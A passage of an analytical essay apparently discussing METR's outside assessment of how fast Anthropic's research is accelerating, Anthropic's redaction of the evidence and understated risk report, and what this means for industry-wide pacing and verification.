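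METR needed Anthropic's internal data to reach this estimate. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable in a race, but it leaves rivals and governments having to trust METR on much of the result. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Even a careful reader of the company's public documents would therefore have underestimated its speed, whether or not anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead.

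This is a particular problem for pacing, which fails if there is too much secrecy. The evaluators Amodei proposes could help, since METR's work shows that outsiders with enough access can correct what a company says about itself.

The assessment also makes Anthropic's position harder to interpret. Its research was accelerating in the same autumn that its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. A critic could conclude that the call was insincere, and a defender could answer that Anthropic would slow down if its competitors did. Outsiders could tell who was right only if the competitors slowed down first, in a way that Anthropic could verify, and Anthropic then had to decide whether to follow. Better measurements of Anthropic's speed would not settle the question.
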